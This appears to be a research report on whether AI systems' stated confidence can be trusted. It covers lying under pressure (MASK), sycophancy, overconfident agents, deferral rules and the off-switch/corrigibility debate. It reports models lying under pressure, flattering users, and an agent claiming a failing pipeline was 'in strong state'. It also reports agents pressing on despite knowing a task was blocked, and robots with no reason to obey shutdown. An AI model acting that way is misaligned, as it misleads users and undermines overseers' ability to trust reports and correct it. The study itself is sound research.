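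The argument establishes that good results on checkable questions are not enough to show that a reporter is honest, but it does not show that training will produce the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues themselves think it plausible at first sight that a reporter would learn to translate, because the system has already worked out what is happening. They reject a method if they find one plausible counterexample, because they want methods that would work even in the worst case. A comment in *Article Review Discovering Latent Knowledge* disputes that imperfect rewards must produce a policy that exploits them, arguing that training reinforces particular computations in the network and does not select directly for the highest score.

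### Honesty about facts

Most research on honesty under pressure examines what models assert, not how confident they say they are. It applies to confidence reports only by analogy, and the analogy is imperfect because, unlike a false statement of fact, a report of 90% confidence can't be shown to be false by a single failed task.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured honesty separately from accuracy. In each of 1,500 examples, they gave a model a situation in which a false statement would serve some purpose, such as writing a press release for an employer with something to hide. They also asked the model about the same fact three times without pressure, and added two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If the neutral answers agreed, the researchers took the shared answer as the model's belief. They counted a statement under pressure as a lie if it contradicted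 this belief, even if the belief was mistaken. They did not count evasive replies or cases without a consistent belief as lies.

The pressure came in six forms. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), these included asking a model to stand by an earlier falsehood, make up statistics or continue a draft that already contained false claims. So in many cases the competing goal was just to do what the user or operator wanted.

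Of the ten models whose lying rates the paper lists, xAI's Grok 2 lied most often (63.0%) and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often (26.6%). Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty, so larger models tended to be more accurate but less honest. Part of the negative correlation may come from the scoring, because larger models gave consistent neutral answers more often and so had more beliefs to contradict. Even so, these results show no sign that honesty comes with scale.

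The researchers also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o about its earlier statements, using a question meant to remove the pressure. Its admissions and denials matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases, which suggests that many of the false statements came from the situation rather than a lack of knowledge.

In December 2025, OpenAI reported training a model to make such admissions. After its main answer, the model wrote a "confession" about whether it had followed its instructions. The confession was rewarded only for honesty and did not affect the reward for the answer. This was meant to remove the side benefit described above, since the model would lose no reward by admitting a fault. OpenAI found that the model often admitted faults that its answer had concealed, and that training improved this modestly. The method still needs a grader who can recognise an honest confession, so it doesn't solve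 the problem of questions that nobody can check. It also concerns failures to follow instructions, which are only loosely related to how likely an answer is to be right.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a milder and more common form of pressure, since resisting it only requires the model to disagree with someone. In the 2024 study *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues found that sycophancy was worse in more capable models. Resistance to it correlated with capability at −66.8% in chat models and −65.6% in base models. Post-training on human approval can't be the whole explanation, because base models have not gone through it. They may have learned sycophancy from text in which people agree with one another.

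Those models are now old, but recent ones still differ widely. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports that, among models that handle both images and text, one form of pressure produced sycophantic reasoning in 31% of cases for Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and 79% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini. Training can reduce some forms of sycophancy more than others. In *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), training reduced the effect of a suggested answer by 15 to 17 points in five models, but it reduced giving in to a follow-up challenge by at most 4 points.

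Despite its title, *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training a model to be sycophantic raised its expected calibration error by only 0.006, which was not statistically significant. A model can apparently become more agreeable without its calibration getting much worse.

*Resist and Update* (2026) used small Qwen models to separate the effect of pressure from that of other changes to a prompt. Pressure without evidence changed 77% of the 7B model's answers and 91% of the 3B model's, while matched changes of style changed none. When the prompt contained real evidence, the model's confidence came within about 2 points of the correct value. The models could therefore revise their confidence properly, but they still changed their answers under pressure.

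### Honesty results in 2026

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card Anthropic released with Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model a MASK honesty rate of 95.4%, the same as the earlier Opus 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5. Mythos Preview answered 70.2% of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with about 46% for the best earlier model. Measured honesty did not rise with knowledge, although a rate of 95.4% leaves little room for improvement.

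A news report, *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026), gives a slightly lower figure for a model released after Opus 4.5, but says Anthropic's results could not be independently verified. In its card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports much less sycophancy and hallucination than in Sonnet 4.6, but weaker alignment overall than in its more capable recent models.

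If Anthropic scored MASK as the original researchers did, these rates are well above the 73.4% implied by Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lying rate in 2025. The negative trend with scale is therefore not inevitable, and training is a likely reason for the change. But MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs, so a model could score 100% and still state 95% confidence in answers it gets right half the time.

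### Habit or goal?

Training can explain most of the overconfidence in current models without any hidden motive. Kalai and colleagues showed that grading answers only as right or wrong rewards guessing, and reward models tend to score confident replies higher. A model trained this way can learn to sound sure without representing what it gains by doing so.

Models also misreport their confidence when nothing is at stake. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found that models from four open families, when asked, stated more confidence in fabrications than in correct answers, with AUROCs between 0.28 and 0.36. Reversing the confidence ratings would give AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.72, so the ratings did contain information. A badly learned habit seems a more likely explanation than a goal, since it is hard to see what a model would gain by expressing more doubt about correct answers than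 about invented ones.

The simplest way to distinguish habit from a response to incentives is to keep the question the same and change what depends on the answer. A habit should produce about the same confidence each time, while a system serving another goal should express more confidence when that helps the goal and less when low confidence helps. Cases where low confidence helps are especially useful because a general tendency to sound sure can't explain understatement.

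Changing the approval threshold provides another test. If an agent must report at least 80% confidence to get approval, the calculation above predicts that its reports will cluster at or just above 80%, and the cluster should move if the threshold changes to 70%. Researchers should also check that the agent's information has not changed, either by telling it its true chance of success, as Arghal and colleagues did, or by reading its estimate with a probe.

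Such tests need many cases. Lovén and colleagues give a bound by which about 600 answers with known results are enough to detect an overstatement of 10 points, with at most a 5% chance of either a false alarm or a miss. About 50 are enough for an overstatement of 35 points.

A positive result would still leave some doubt about the cause. The model might have learned only to agree whenever a user objects, or to sound sure whenever a prompt mentions payment, without pursuing any further goal. A better test would use kinds of stakes that never appeared in training, since a more general goal should carry over to them but a habit tied to familiar cues should not.

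The difference matters for recalibration, which can correct a stable habit but may fail when the stakes change. In Arghal and colleagues' mathematics test, the model's reports of 90% or more were right 86.8% of the time on the direct questions. Someone who relied on that figure once the model was earning fees would have been about 13 points too optimistic.

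## Which of the two do deferral schemes need?

A deferral scheme lets a system answer some cases and passes the uncertain ones to a human or another system. Some schemes need only good information about the first system's reliability, while others also need that system to report the information or act on it.

### When asking is cheaper than answering

The standard rule comes from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on programs that sort patterns into classes and may reject a pattern instead of classifying it. Suppose that an error costs L and a referral costs c. If an answer has a chance q of being right, giving it costs L(1 − q) on average, so the system should answer only when

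L(1 − q) < c, or q > 1 − c/L

If the penalty is 10 for an error and 2 for a referral, the threshold is 80%. This assumes, for now, that the human who receives the referral always answers correctly.

Systems A to D from the first section all get 70 of 100 questions right. A always states 70% confidence. B accurately states 95% on the easier half of the questions and 45% on the harder half, C inflates these numbers to 99% and 90%, and D always states 99%. The table gives the cost per 100 questions if an operator applies the 80% threshold to these stated confidences, and if the operator instead fits the threshold to labelled cases (those whose right answers are known).

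| System | Questions answered at 80% | Cost at 80% | Cost with a fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| B | 50 | 125 | 125 |
| C | 100 | 300 | 125 |
| D | 100 | 300 | 200 |

B answers the easier half of the questions, makes 2.5 errors on average, and refers the other 50. Its total penalty is 125, with 25 from errors and 100 from referrals. A refers every question. C and D answer every question and make 30 errors each.

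A's confidence carries no information about individual questions, but A still costs less than C because its average confidence is accurate, which is enough to show that answering everything would be a mistake. B costs 75 less than A because its confidence also distinguishes the two halves. With labelled cases, the operator can move C's threshold to between 90% and 99% and get the same result as with B. With D, the operator can only answer everything or refer everything, so the cost can't fall below 200.

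C's fitted threshold depends on the costs the operator had in mind when choosing it. If a referral cost 6 instead of 2, Chow's threshold would fall to 40%, and B would answer every question at a cost of 300. C would keep referring its harder half under the old threshold, at a cost of 325, until the operator fitted a new one. Recalibrating C's numbers avoids this, because an operator with true probabilities can calculate the right threshold for any costs.

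A fitted threshold also works only if C behaves the same way on new cases. Suppose C keeps its two levels on the labelled cases but states 99% on all others, which the operator cannot detect from the labelled cases. If the operator sets the cut-off at, say, 95%, C answers every new question and the cost on those questions stays at 300.

A milder problem arises when the errors in a system's probabilities differ between kinds of case. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. If a system states 90% confidence on both legal and medical questions, but gets 90% of the legal ones and 60% of the medical ones right, no single threshold suits both subjects. Separate thresholds work if the operator has labelled cases from each subject.

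### Who reads the signal and who acts on it

Every useful deferral scheme needs discrimination. Its other requirements depend on whether an operator or the system makes the decision, and on where the signal comes from.

| Scheme | Calibration | Faithful reporting | Stability on new kinds of case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator reads answer probabilities or sample agreement | Not if labelled cases are available | Not needed | Needed |
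| Operator reads a probe | Not if labelled cases are available | Not needed | Needed, and often weak |
| Operator trusts the system's statement | Needed | Needed | Needed, also when the stakes change |
| System decides for itself to stop and ask | Needed in the estimate it acts on | Needed in its choices | Needed |

An operator who reads answer probabilities can work with a system like C. Xie and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on seven tasks. The models' average AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.81 and their average ECE from 0.11 to 0.26, so their probabilities ranked answers fairly well but were far from accurate. In a separate trivia test, the researchers retrieved supporting text only when a model's confidence was low. This gave 95% of the largest possible gain in accuracy with 58% of the retrievals. An operator can also use agreement among sampled answers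 as the measure of confidence, but if reward training has made a model give the same answer every time, the operator has a System D and no threshold helps.

With a probe, the operator doesn't have to rely on the model's statements, but the scheme may work poorly on new subjects and let through the model's most confident mistakes.

If the operator takes stated confidence at face value, a deferral scheme needs calibration, but calibration is not enough. A system with B's information that always stated 70% would be calibrated but would cost 200 instead of 125. A system's stated confidence also has to reflect its self-knowledge, and that self-knowledge has to be good. A correction fitted to past statements may stop working once the stakes change.

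When the system itself decides whether to defer, it may not give the operator a confidence estimate to correct. A system that applies Chow's rule perfectly to C's inflated estimates will answer everything and cost 300. The operator can only change its instructions or training.

Real schemes can combine these arrangements. Guo and colleagues used a probe on the activations around their model's "uncertain" marker to decide whether to retrieve more information. The combination triggered retrieval for 128 of 848 wrong answers (15.1%) before training and 576 of 653 (88.2%) after. The trigger's precision also rose, from 53.5% to 83.2%, so the improvement did not come just from retrieving more often. The marker determined which activations the probe read, and the probe prevented some of the needless retrievals that unnecessary markers would have caused.

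### When the second opinion can also be wrong

Chow's rule treats every referral as equally useful, but experts make more mistakes on some cases than on others. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier and its referral rule together on examples that include both the right answer and the expert's answer. If only errors count, the best policy is to refer a case when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. B should therefore refer its harder half to an expert who gets 80% of those questions right, but not to one who gets 40% right.

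The method treats "refer" as one more class that the classifier can choose. The loss on each example is

−ln p(right answer) − m · ln p(refer)

where m is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the classifier's best answer has a chance q of being right and the expert has a chance e. The average loss is lowest when the classifier gives its best answer the probability q/(1 + e) and gives "refer" the probability e/(1 + e). The denominators are the same, so choosing the larger of the two amounts to comparing q with e. At q = 45% and e = 80%, the two probabilities are 25% and 44%, and the classifier refers the case.

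A classifier with an added "refer" option can make the right referrals without giving valid probabilities. If it puts probability p on "refer", the implied chance that the expert is right is e = p/(1 − p), so a p of 60% implies a chance of 150%. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) found estimates above 100% in practice and notes that the classifier can still defer correctly even then. In *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) traced the problem to the symmetry of the earlier loss functions and proposed an asymmetric one that gives valid probabilities. The poor calibration therefore came from the loss function and is not inherent to deferral.

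Another approach is to train the classifier alone, estimate its confidence and the expert's separately, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail when the classifier has limited capacity. In their example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, and the classifier can only draw a straight line between classes. Trained alone, the classifier has to fit both groups and probably fits neither. Trained together with the referral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and learn the smaller one well. Better estimates of its own errors would not have made the separately trained classifier more accurate on the smaller group, where the team needed it.

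In a model cascade, a cheap model answers first and passes some questions to a larger, more expensive one. Let r be the larger model's chance of being right. Passing a question on pays when

c < L(r − q)

With the costs above, deferring is worthwhile only if the larger model is at least 20 percentage points more likely to be right. On B's harder half, a larger model that is right 80% of the time would reduce the cost per question from 5.5 to 4, including the fee of 2, while one that is right 60% of the time would raise it to 6. Because some questions are hard for both models, a cascade needs an estimate of whether the larger model would do better, as well as the small model's confidence.

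### Guarantees that allow for poor confidence scores

Conformal methods choose a threshold from labelled cases in a way that guarantees a limit on errors, however poor the confidence scores are. One version works as follows. Take n labelled cases, and let k be the number that the system would answer wrongly at a given threshold. Choose the lowest threshold for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest acceptable rate of wrong answers among all cases, including those the system refers. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next case is an error. If future cases come from the same source as the labelled ones, the chance that the system will answer the next case and get it wrong is at most α.

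With 200 labelled cases and a limit of 5%, the rule allows up to nine wrong answers. B gives five if it answers only its easier half, and C gives five if its threshold is above 90%. A and D would give 60 if they answered at all, so they have to refer everything. The guarantee holds for all four systems, but for A and D only because they answer nothing. A better-known version of the method returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, and an operator can refer every question whose set has more than one member. Poor scores make the sets larger and referrals more frequent.

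The limit is an average over all cases, so a system can stay below it while doing badly on a rare kind of question. Conformal methods can replace calibration but not stability, because the limit is guaranteed only if future cases resemble the labelled ones. If C states 99% on every new question, it will answer 30% of them wrongly despite the 5% limit.

### Deferring because of doubt about the goal

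A system might also defer because it is unsure what people want, even if it is sure what its actions will do. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) models this case. A robot can act, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's payoff from acting is U, the action's value to the human, which the robot doesn't know. Switching off is worth zero. If the human knows what she wants and allows only actions with a positive value, waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). This is never less than the value of acting or switching off, and it is more than both if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

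Suppose the robot believes that an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and waiting for the human to decide is worth 6. If the human decides wrongly 10% of the time, waiting is worth 5, so the robot should still wait. But if the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting only 8.9, so it will act. The robot defers because of its own uncertainty, and nobody has to read a confidence report. Unjustified certainty about human preferences can therefore remove the deference.

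Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, bases his objection on this dependence. A robot of this kind follows a shutdown command because the command gives it information about which actions are valuable. Carey constructs cases in which a programmer's mistake in the robot's model of human values rules out that information in advance, so the robot has no reason to obey even if the people giving the command are right. He argues for systems that follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified component works correctly. In this report's terms, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive deference from the system's knowledge of its own uncertainty, while Carey wants a disposition to defer that survives when that knowledge is wrong.

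### Can agents tell when they will fail?

An operator might want to step in before an AI agent starts a long task, while it works or when it has finished. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. All were overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except within the Claude family.

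Barkan and colleagues then offered each model nine contracts in a row. The model earned a dollar if it accepted a contract and succeeded, lost a dollar if it accepted and failed, and saw the results of its earlier attempts. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve about half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while perfect predictions would earn 50 cents per contract offered. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts, as would the system described above that applies Chow's rule perfectly to inflated numbers.

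Experience helped some models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth one, and its profits rose. It had learned to be more cautious, much as an operator could make C more cautious by raising the threshold, but it had become no better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and earned roughly nothing.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used harder tasks, 100 software problems that usually require changes to several files. A second copy of the same model, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance of success either from the problem alone or after seeing the finished changes.

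| Agent | Tasks solved | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC beforehand | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished work did not help and may have made discrimination slightly worse, though with 100 tasks the differences are not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassured the reviewer. In one case, the estimate rose from 45% to 82% after the reviewer saw changes that later failed. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence. It may also have improved discrimination for Claude and Gemini, but it lowered GPT's estimates by about the same amount for good and bad work.

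Ordinary recalibration did better for GPT, reducing the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. But recalibration doesn't change the order of the estimates, and an AUROC of 0.58 is little better than chance. The corrected reviewer would resemble System A, giving nearly every piece of work an estimate of about 35%. At a threshold of 80%, it would send all or nearly all of the work to a human.

Agents can also sound confident without checking their results. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on AI research tasks, describes an agent that wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the baseline's was 3,395. The agent made optimistic remarks after changing the code or launching new jobs, without first comparing its results with the baseline.

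Results are much better at the end of long web searches. In *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), five open models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters stated their confidence at every step as they searched for answers to difficult questions. Their confidence at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85. The task may explain the difference from the coding results, since a page that matches every clue in a question is strong evidence for an answer, whereas code can look right and still fail its tests. The search agents also judged their own searches, while the reviewers in the coding study judged work they had not done.

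Halfway through a search, however, none of the signals that Li and colleagues compared had an average AUROC above 0.60, and even 90% of the way through, none reached 0.70. They attribute this to changes of direction. On one set of questions, 87% of the searches contained at least one such change, with an average of 8.5 per search, so low confidence in the current approach did little to predict how the next one would go. Before the last change of direction, the correlation between confidence and the final result was below 0.15, and it rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 within five steps afterwards. In their experiments, letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence was low worked better than interrupting it. This suits tasks where a failed attempt wastes only time and money, but it doesn't help if the agent may do something irreversible before it finishes.

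Training can improve the early signal somewhat. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent to state its confidence at each step of a simulated household task, and scored every statement against the final outcome. This applies the calibration reward from the earlier section on training to a whole episode instead of one answer. The ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent's success rate did not fall. Early in the task, the AUROC rose by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the exact reward. When the agent was rewarded only for using the right format, the rise was a statistically insignificant 0.02.

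Hathidara also tested where the gain came from and found that the trained agent could predict from the first step which tasks it would probably fail, but was much less able to tell a successful attempt from an unsuccessful one at the same task. Its confidence could therefore help an operator decide which tasks to give to a human, but would be a poor guide to when to intervene in an attempt. A single score can hide this difference. In a separate experiment on recorded episodes, the trained confidence had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.85 across three environments, but a predictor given only how far the episode had gone and how much the agent had written scored 0.79 to 0.86.

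### Do agents ask for help when they should?

Predicting failure is useful to an operator only if somebody acts on the prediction. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stop when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. In one task of each pair, the agent should go ahead. The other task has a single change that makes going ahead wrong, such as a missing detail, conflicting records or a tool that fails. An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

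The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, models succeeded on 81% of the tasks where they should act and 59% of those where they should stop. Success on one task of a pair was almost unrelated to success on the other, with an average correlation of −0.10. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at stopping than older ones, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting and worse at stopping. These opposite trends suggest that restraint depends on how developers train a model and does not come automatically with skill.

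Many of the agents failed despite having the information they needed. When the reason to stop appeared only during the task, 74% of the failing agents had already received it in a tool's output and carried on. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Under Chow's rule, an agent should also ask more readily when an error would do more harm. But the models refused or asked for clarification in 63% of replies on tasks that involved changing something and in 62% on tasks that only called for a report. The comparison is rough, because a wrong report can also be harmful, but it gives no evidence that the models considered the consequences of acting.

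The test measures something broader than self-knowledge, because an agent may know how likely it is to carry out an instruction and still fail to notice that the instruction is ambiguous. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) also measures something broader. It removed or obscured three to five essential pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Agents could ask for the missing information through a tool, where another language model played the part of a knowledgeable human and answered only questions that addressed a real gap.

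With all the information supplied, four leading models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks in up to three attempts. When they had to decide for themselves what to ask, they solved 4% to 24%. The drop is this large partly because missing one gap is enough to fail a task. An agent with an independent 80% chance of noticing each gap would find all four in a typical task only 41% of the time. But the models found well under 80% of the gaps. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% and GPT-5.3-Codex found 14%, and on programming tasks every model found less than 40%.

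Trinh and colleagues also found that when the GPT models failed, they had mostly acted on false assumptions and seldom noticed that anything was missing. Claude noticed more often, but in 45% of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. Better self-knowledge might help the GPT models, but in these cases Claude already had the information that a deferral scheme needs and did not act on it.

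Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to ask for help. It earned 0.3 for each question that addressed a real gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final reward for the share of gaps found. After training, it asked better questions and solved more of the tasks kept out of training. Training only on database tasks also improved results on programming tasks, and vice versa, though by less than training on the same kind of task. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty that it can't resolve alone. The evidence for that is still thin, because each test used only 30 new tasks, and both kinds of task had the same sort of gaps, the same tool for asking, and the same simulated human, who was always available and never wrong.

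## What would still hold if AI were built differently?

Chow's rule for referring uncertain cases would apply just as well to a kind of system nobody has designed yet as it does to language models. But using the rule requires the probability that an answer is right, and whether anyone can supply that depends on the system.

Almost all the evidence on language models so far comes from transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models. These models learn to predict text one token at a time and then go through post-training. If developers changed how they build or train the leading systems, some of this evidence could become irrelevant while the rest still held.

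### Two ways to depend on a system

A deferral scheme can depend on how a system is built, or on what the system can do and tends to do. An operator who reads the probability of an answer letter needs a system that computes such a probability. An operator who relies on stated confidence can use any system that can communicate, provided it has self-knowledge and reports it.

Suppose a developer replaces System B, whose stated confidence is accurate, with a system of a completely different design. The new system has no answer probabilities but states the same confidence as B. A scheme that uses stated confidence works as before, while one that reads answer probabilities stops working. Now suppose the developer keeps B's design but trains it on human approval until it states 99% confidence every time. The scheme that uses stated confidence now fails. A rule that mentions no architecture therefore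 still works when only the design changes, but it can fail when the system's behaviour changes.

It may be easier to predict what a new system can do than what it will tend to do. When Ren and colleagues compared chat models in 2024, scores on ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations, had an 82.2% correlation with general capability. On MACHIAVELLI, which measures how models behave in text adventure games, the correlation was −49.9%, so more capable models tended to behave worse. By analogy, a more capable system of a new design might well have self-knowledge without reporting it. However, Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction between ability and tendency without measurements. Calibration also fits neither pattern, since its correlation with accuracy was low.

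### What carries over from the training objective

A proper scoring rule penalises miscalibration in any system trained with it. Kalai and colleagues say their analysis does not rely on transformers or next-word prediction. They treat a model as a probability distribution over whole texts. In their view, producing text word by word is no more statistically significant than people speaking one word at a time. They allow that a particular architecture can add errors of its own.

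The design still matters in one respect, because the system must be able to represent the corrections that would lower its loss. Błasiok and colleagues give decision trees as an example of a design that can. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions and assigns a probability at the end of each branch, so it can turn every 70% into 60% by changing those numbers. Logistic regression can't do this, so it can stay miscalibrated. A new design should therefore end up calibrated if it can represent simple corrections to its probabilities and if training with a proper scoring rule gives it a low loss on new cases.

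### Reward training as a partial test

Language models have already been through part of such a change, as developers have added more and more reinforcement learning to text prediction. The architecture stayed much the same, so it can't explain the resulting loss of calibration. Ren and colleagues, for example, found that RMS calibration error was on average 11.5% higher in chat models than in base models. This fits the theory, which guarantees calibration only when models are trained with a proper scoring rule.

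The test is partial because all these models began by predicting text. Reward training damaged the calibration they had gained from that stage, though the ranking of their probabilities often remained useful. A system trained by reward from the start would skip that stage and might have no answer probabilities to inspect.

A system trained by reinforcement learning could still contain an estimate of its own chances of success. Many forms of reinforcement learning, including PPO, train a second predictor, called a critic, to estimate how much reward the system will earn. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, and the critic learns by minimising its squared error against the final outcome, then its loss is the Brier score. Its best output is the system's true chance of success from its current position. Reward training can therefore include a proper scoring rule for the system's own prospects.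 But nothing in this training makes the system report the critic's estimate, and developers can discard the critic afterwards. GRPO has no critic, because it compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts.

### The history of image classifiers

Researchers had a similar debate about image classifiers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a five-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer network of the kind used in 2017. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The new one was more accurate, but its confidence was far too high. In further tests, calibration got worse as networks got deeper or wider.

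"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" attributes overconfidence to the way networks lower their training loss. After a network has classified nearly all its training images correctly, it can keep lowering the loss just by becoming more confident. In one training run, the loss on new images got worse while the error rate on those images improved from 29% to 27%, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have kept training.

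Four years later, the trend seemed to have reversed. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) measured 180 models from 16 families and found that some of the newest were both highly accurate and well calibrated. The best-calibrated families were the Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, which don't use convolutions, the small sliding filters in most earlier image networks. These families kept their advantage after the researchers corrected every model's temperature. Neither model size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained the advantage. In one model from another family, increasing the pretraining set from 1.3 million to 300 million images left the ECE at 0.0185. The paper concluded that architecture was probably a major cause.

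If calibration depends on architecture, the next change of architecture could make it worse again. Nakkiran and colleagues argue instead that it depends on when training stops. Developers of language models watch the loss on text kept out of training and stop before it rises. Developers of image classifiers care about the error rate and often continue while the loss on new images gets worse. Błasiok and colleagues similarly attribute the difference to older classifiers memorising small datasets.

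*The Calibration Generalization Gap* (Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct evidence for this explanation. The researchers trained a small ViT to tell cars from trucks, making 100 passes over the same 10,000 images. Early in training, its ECE on new images was below 0.05, even though it got more than 20% of them wrong. As it memorised the training images, it became confident about nearly everything, and its ECE on new images rose until it was close to its error rate. By then it resembled System D. When the researchers gave the ViT fresh images on every pass, its ECE on new images stayed at about 0.05 or less.

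The same architecture was well calibrated or badly overconfident depending on how the researchers trained it. Carrell and colleagues also tested several other designs, including older convolutional ones. In each, the difference in ECE between training and new images was no larger than the difference in error rate. A network that does almost as well on new images as on its training images should therefore be well calibrated, whatever its design.

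I would put more weight on training than on architecture here, but the evidence doesn't rule out a role for both.

 

The bound limits miscalibration, but architecture could still affect how much remains below that limit. Memorisation alone also makes it hard to explain why pretraining on 300 million images gave no better calibration than pretraining on 1.3 million. One possible reason is that nearly all the models compared finished training on the same set of 1.3 million images and could have memorised those. Longer pretraining also made models more accurate but worse calibrated, which fits the explanation based on stopping times. However, the three papers that favour this explanation are not independent, because Nakkiran is an author on all three.

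Minderer and colleagues also tested calibration on images altered by, for example, blur or compression. Calibration generally got worse, but more slowly in the ViT and MLP-Mixer families. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images and better calibrated on altered ones. Testing on familiar cases can therefore mislead researchers about how size will affect calibration on unfamiliar ones.

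### Language models that do not write from left to right

Diffusion language models are a more recent test. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of hidden tokens and predicts them all at once. It typically fixes the tokens it is most confident about, then predicts the rest again with those in place. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that calibration has an unusually direct role in these models, because confidence determines which tokens the model fixes and when. Overconfidence can therefore change the answer as well as how reliable it seems.

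These models learn by predicting hidden tokens under log loss, which gives some theoretical reason to expect calibrated token probabilities, but those don't guarantee calibrated whole answers. Suppose the right answer is equally likely to be "New York" or "Los Angeles". The model gives "New" and "Los" 50% each in the first position, and "York" and "Angeles" 50% each in the second. If it draws both words at once, half of its answers will be "New Angeles" or "Los York", even though every token probability was right. Filling one position before the other avoids the problem but takes an extra step. *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that later steps may also become overconfident in text that is locally fluent but inconsistent as a whole, and describes uncertainty about whole sequences as an open problem for evaluation.

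In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models*, Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) explain that the usual measures of confidence fit diffusion models poorly because the models don't directly supply left-to-right token probabilities, and the exact probability of a whole answer generally can't be computed. Repeated sampling works but loses the speed advantage that makes these models attractive. Instead, they hid random parts of a finished answer and measured how much probability the model gave to the missing words. They also compared the model's intermediate drafts with its final answer, since drafts that keep changing in meaning suggest uncertainty. Across eight datasets and four models, a combination of such signals came close to the best sampling methods with up to 100 times less extra computation. An operator would still need labelled cases to convert the resulting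 scores into probabilities of being right.

In *Unsure but Certain*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026) compared two diffusion models with two ordinary language models on grade-school word problems. They asked each question in its original form and with some of its letters swapped, and measured the model's confidence as an average of its token probabilities.

| Model | Type | AUROC, original | AUROC, letters swapped | Wrong answers with confidence above 95%, letters swapped |
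|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Diffusion | 0.664 | 0.575 | 99.2% |
| DREAM 7B | Diffusion | 0.565 | 0.540 | 18.0% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | Left to right | 0.741 | 0.628 | 2.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Left to right | 0.624 | 0.612 | 8.9% |

Swapping letters lowered LLaDA's accuracy from 56% to 37%, but its average confidence fell only from 98.8% to 98.2%. Correcting its temperature reduced the expected calibration error from 0.610 to 0.133 but left the AUROC at 0.575.

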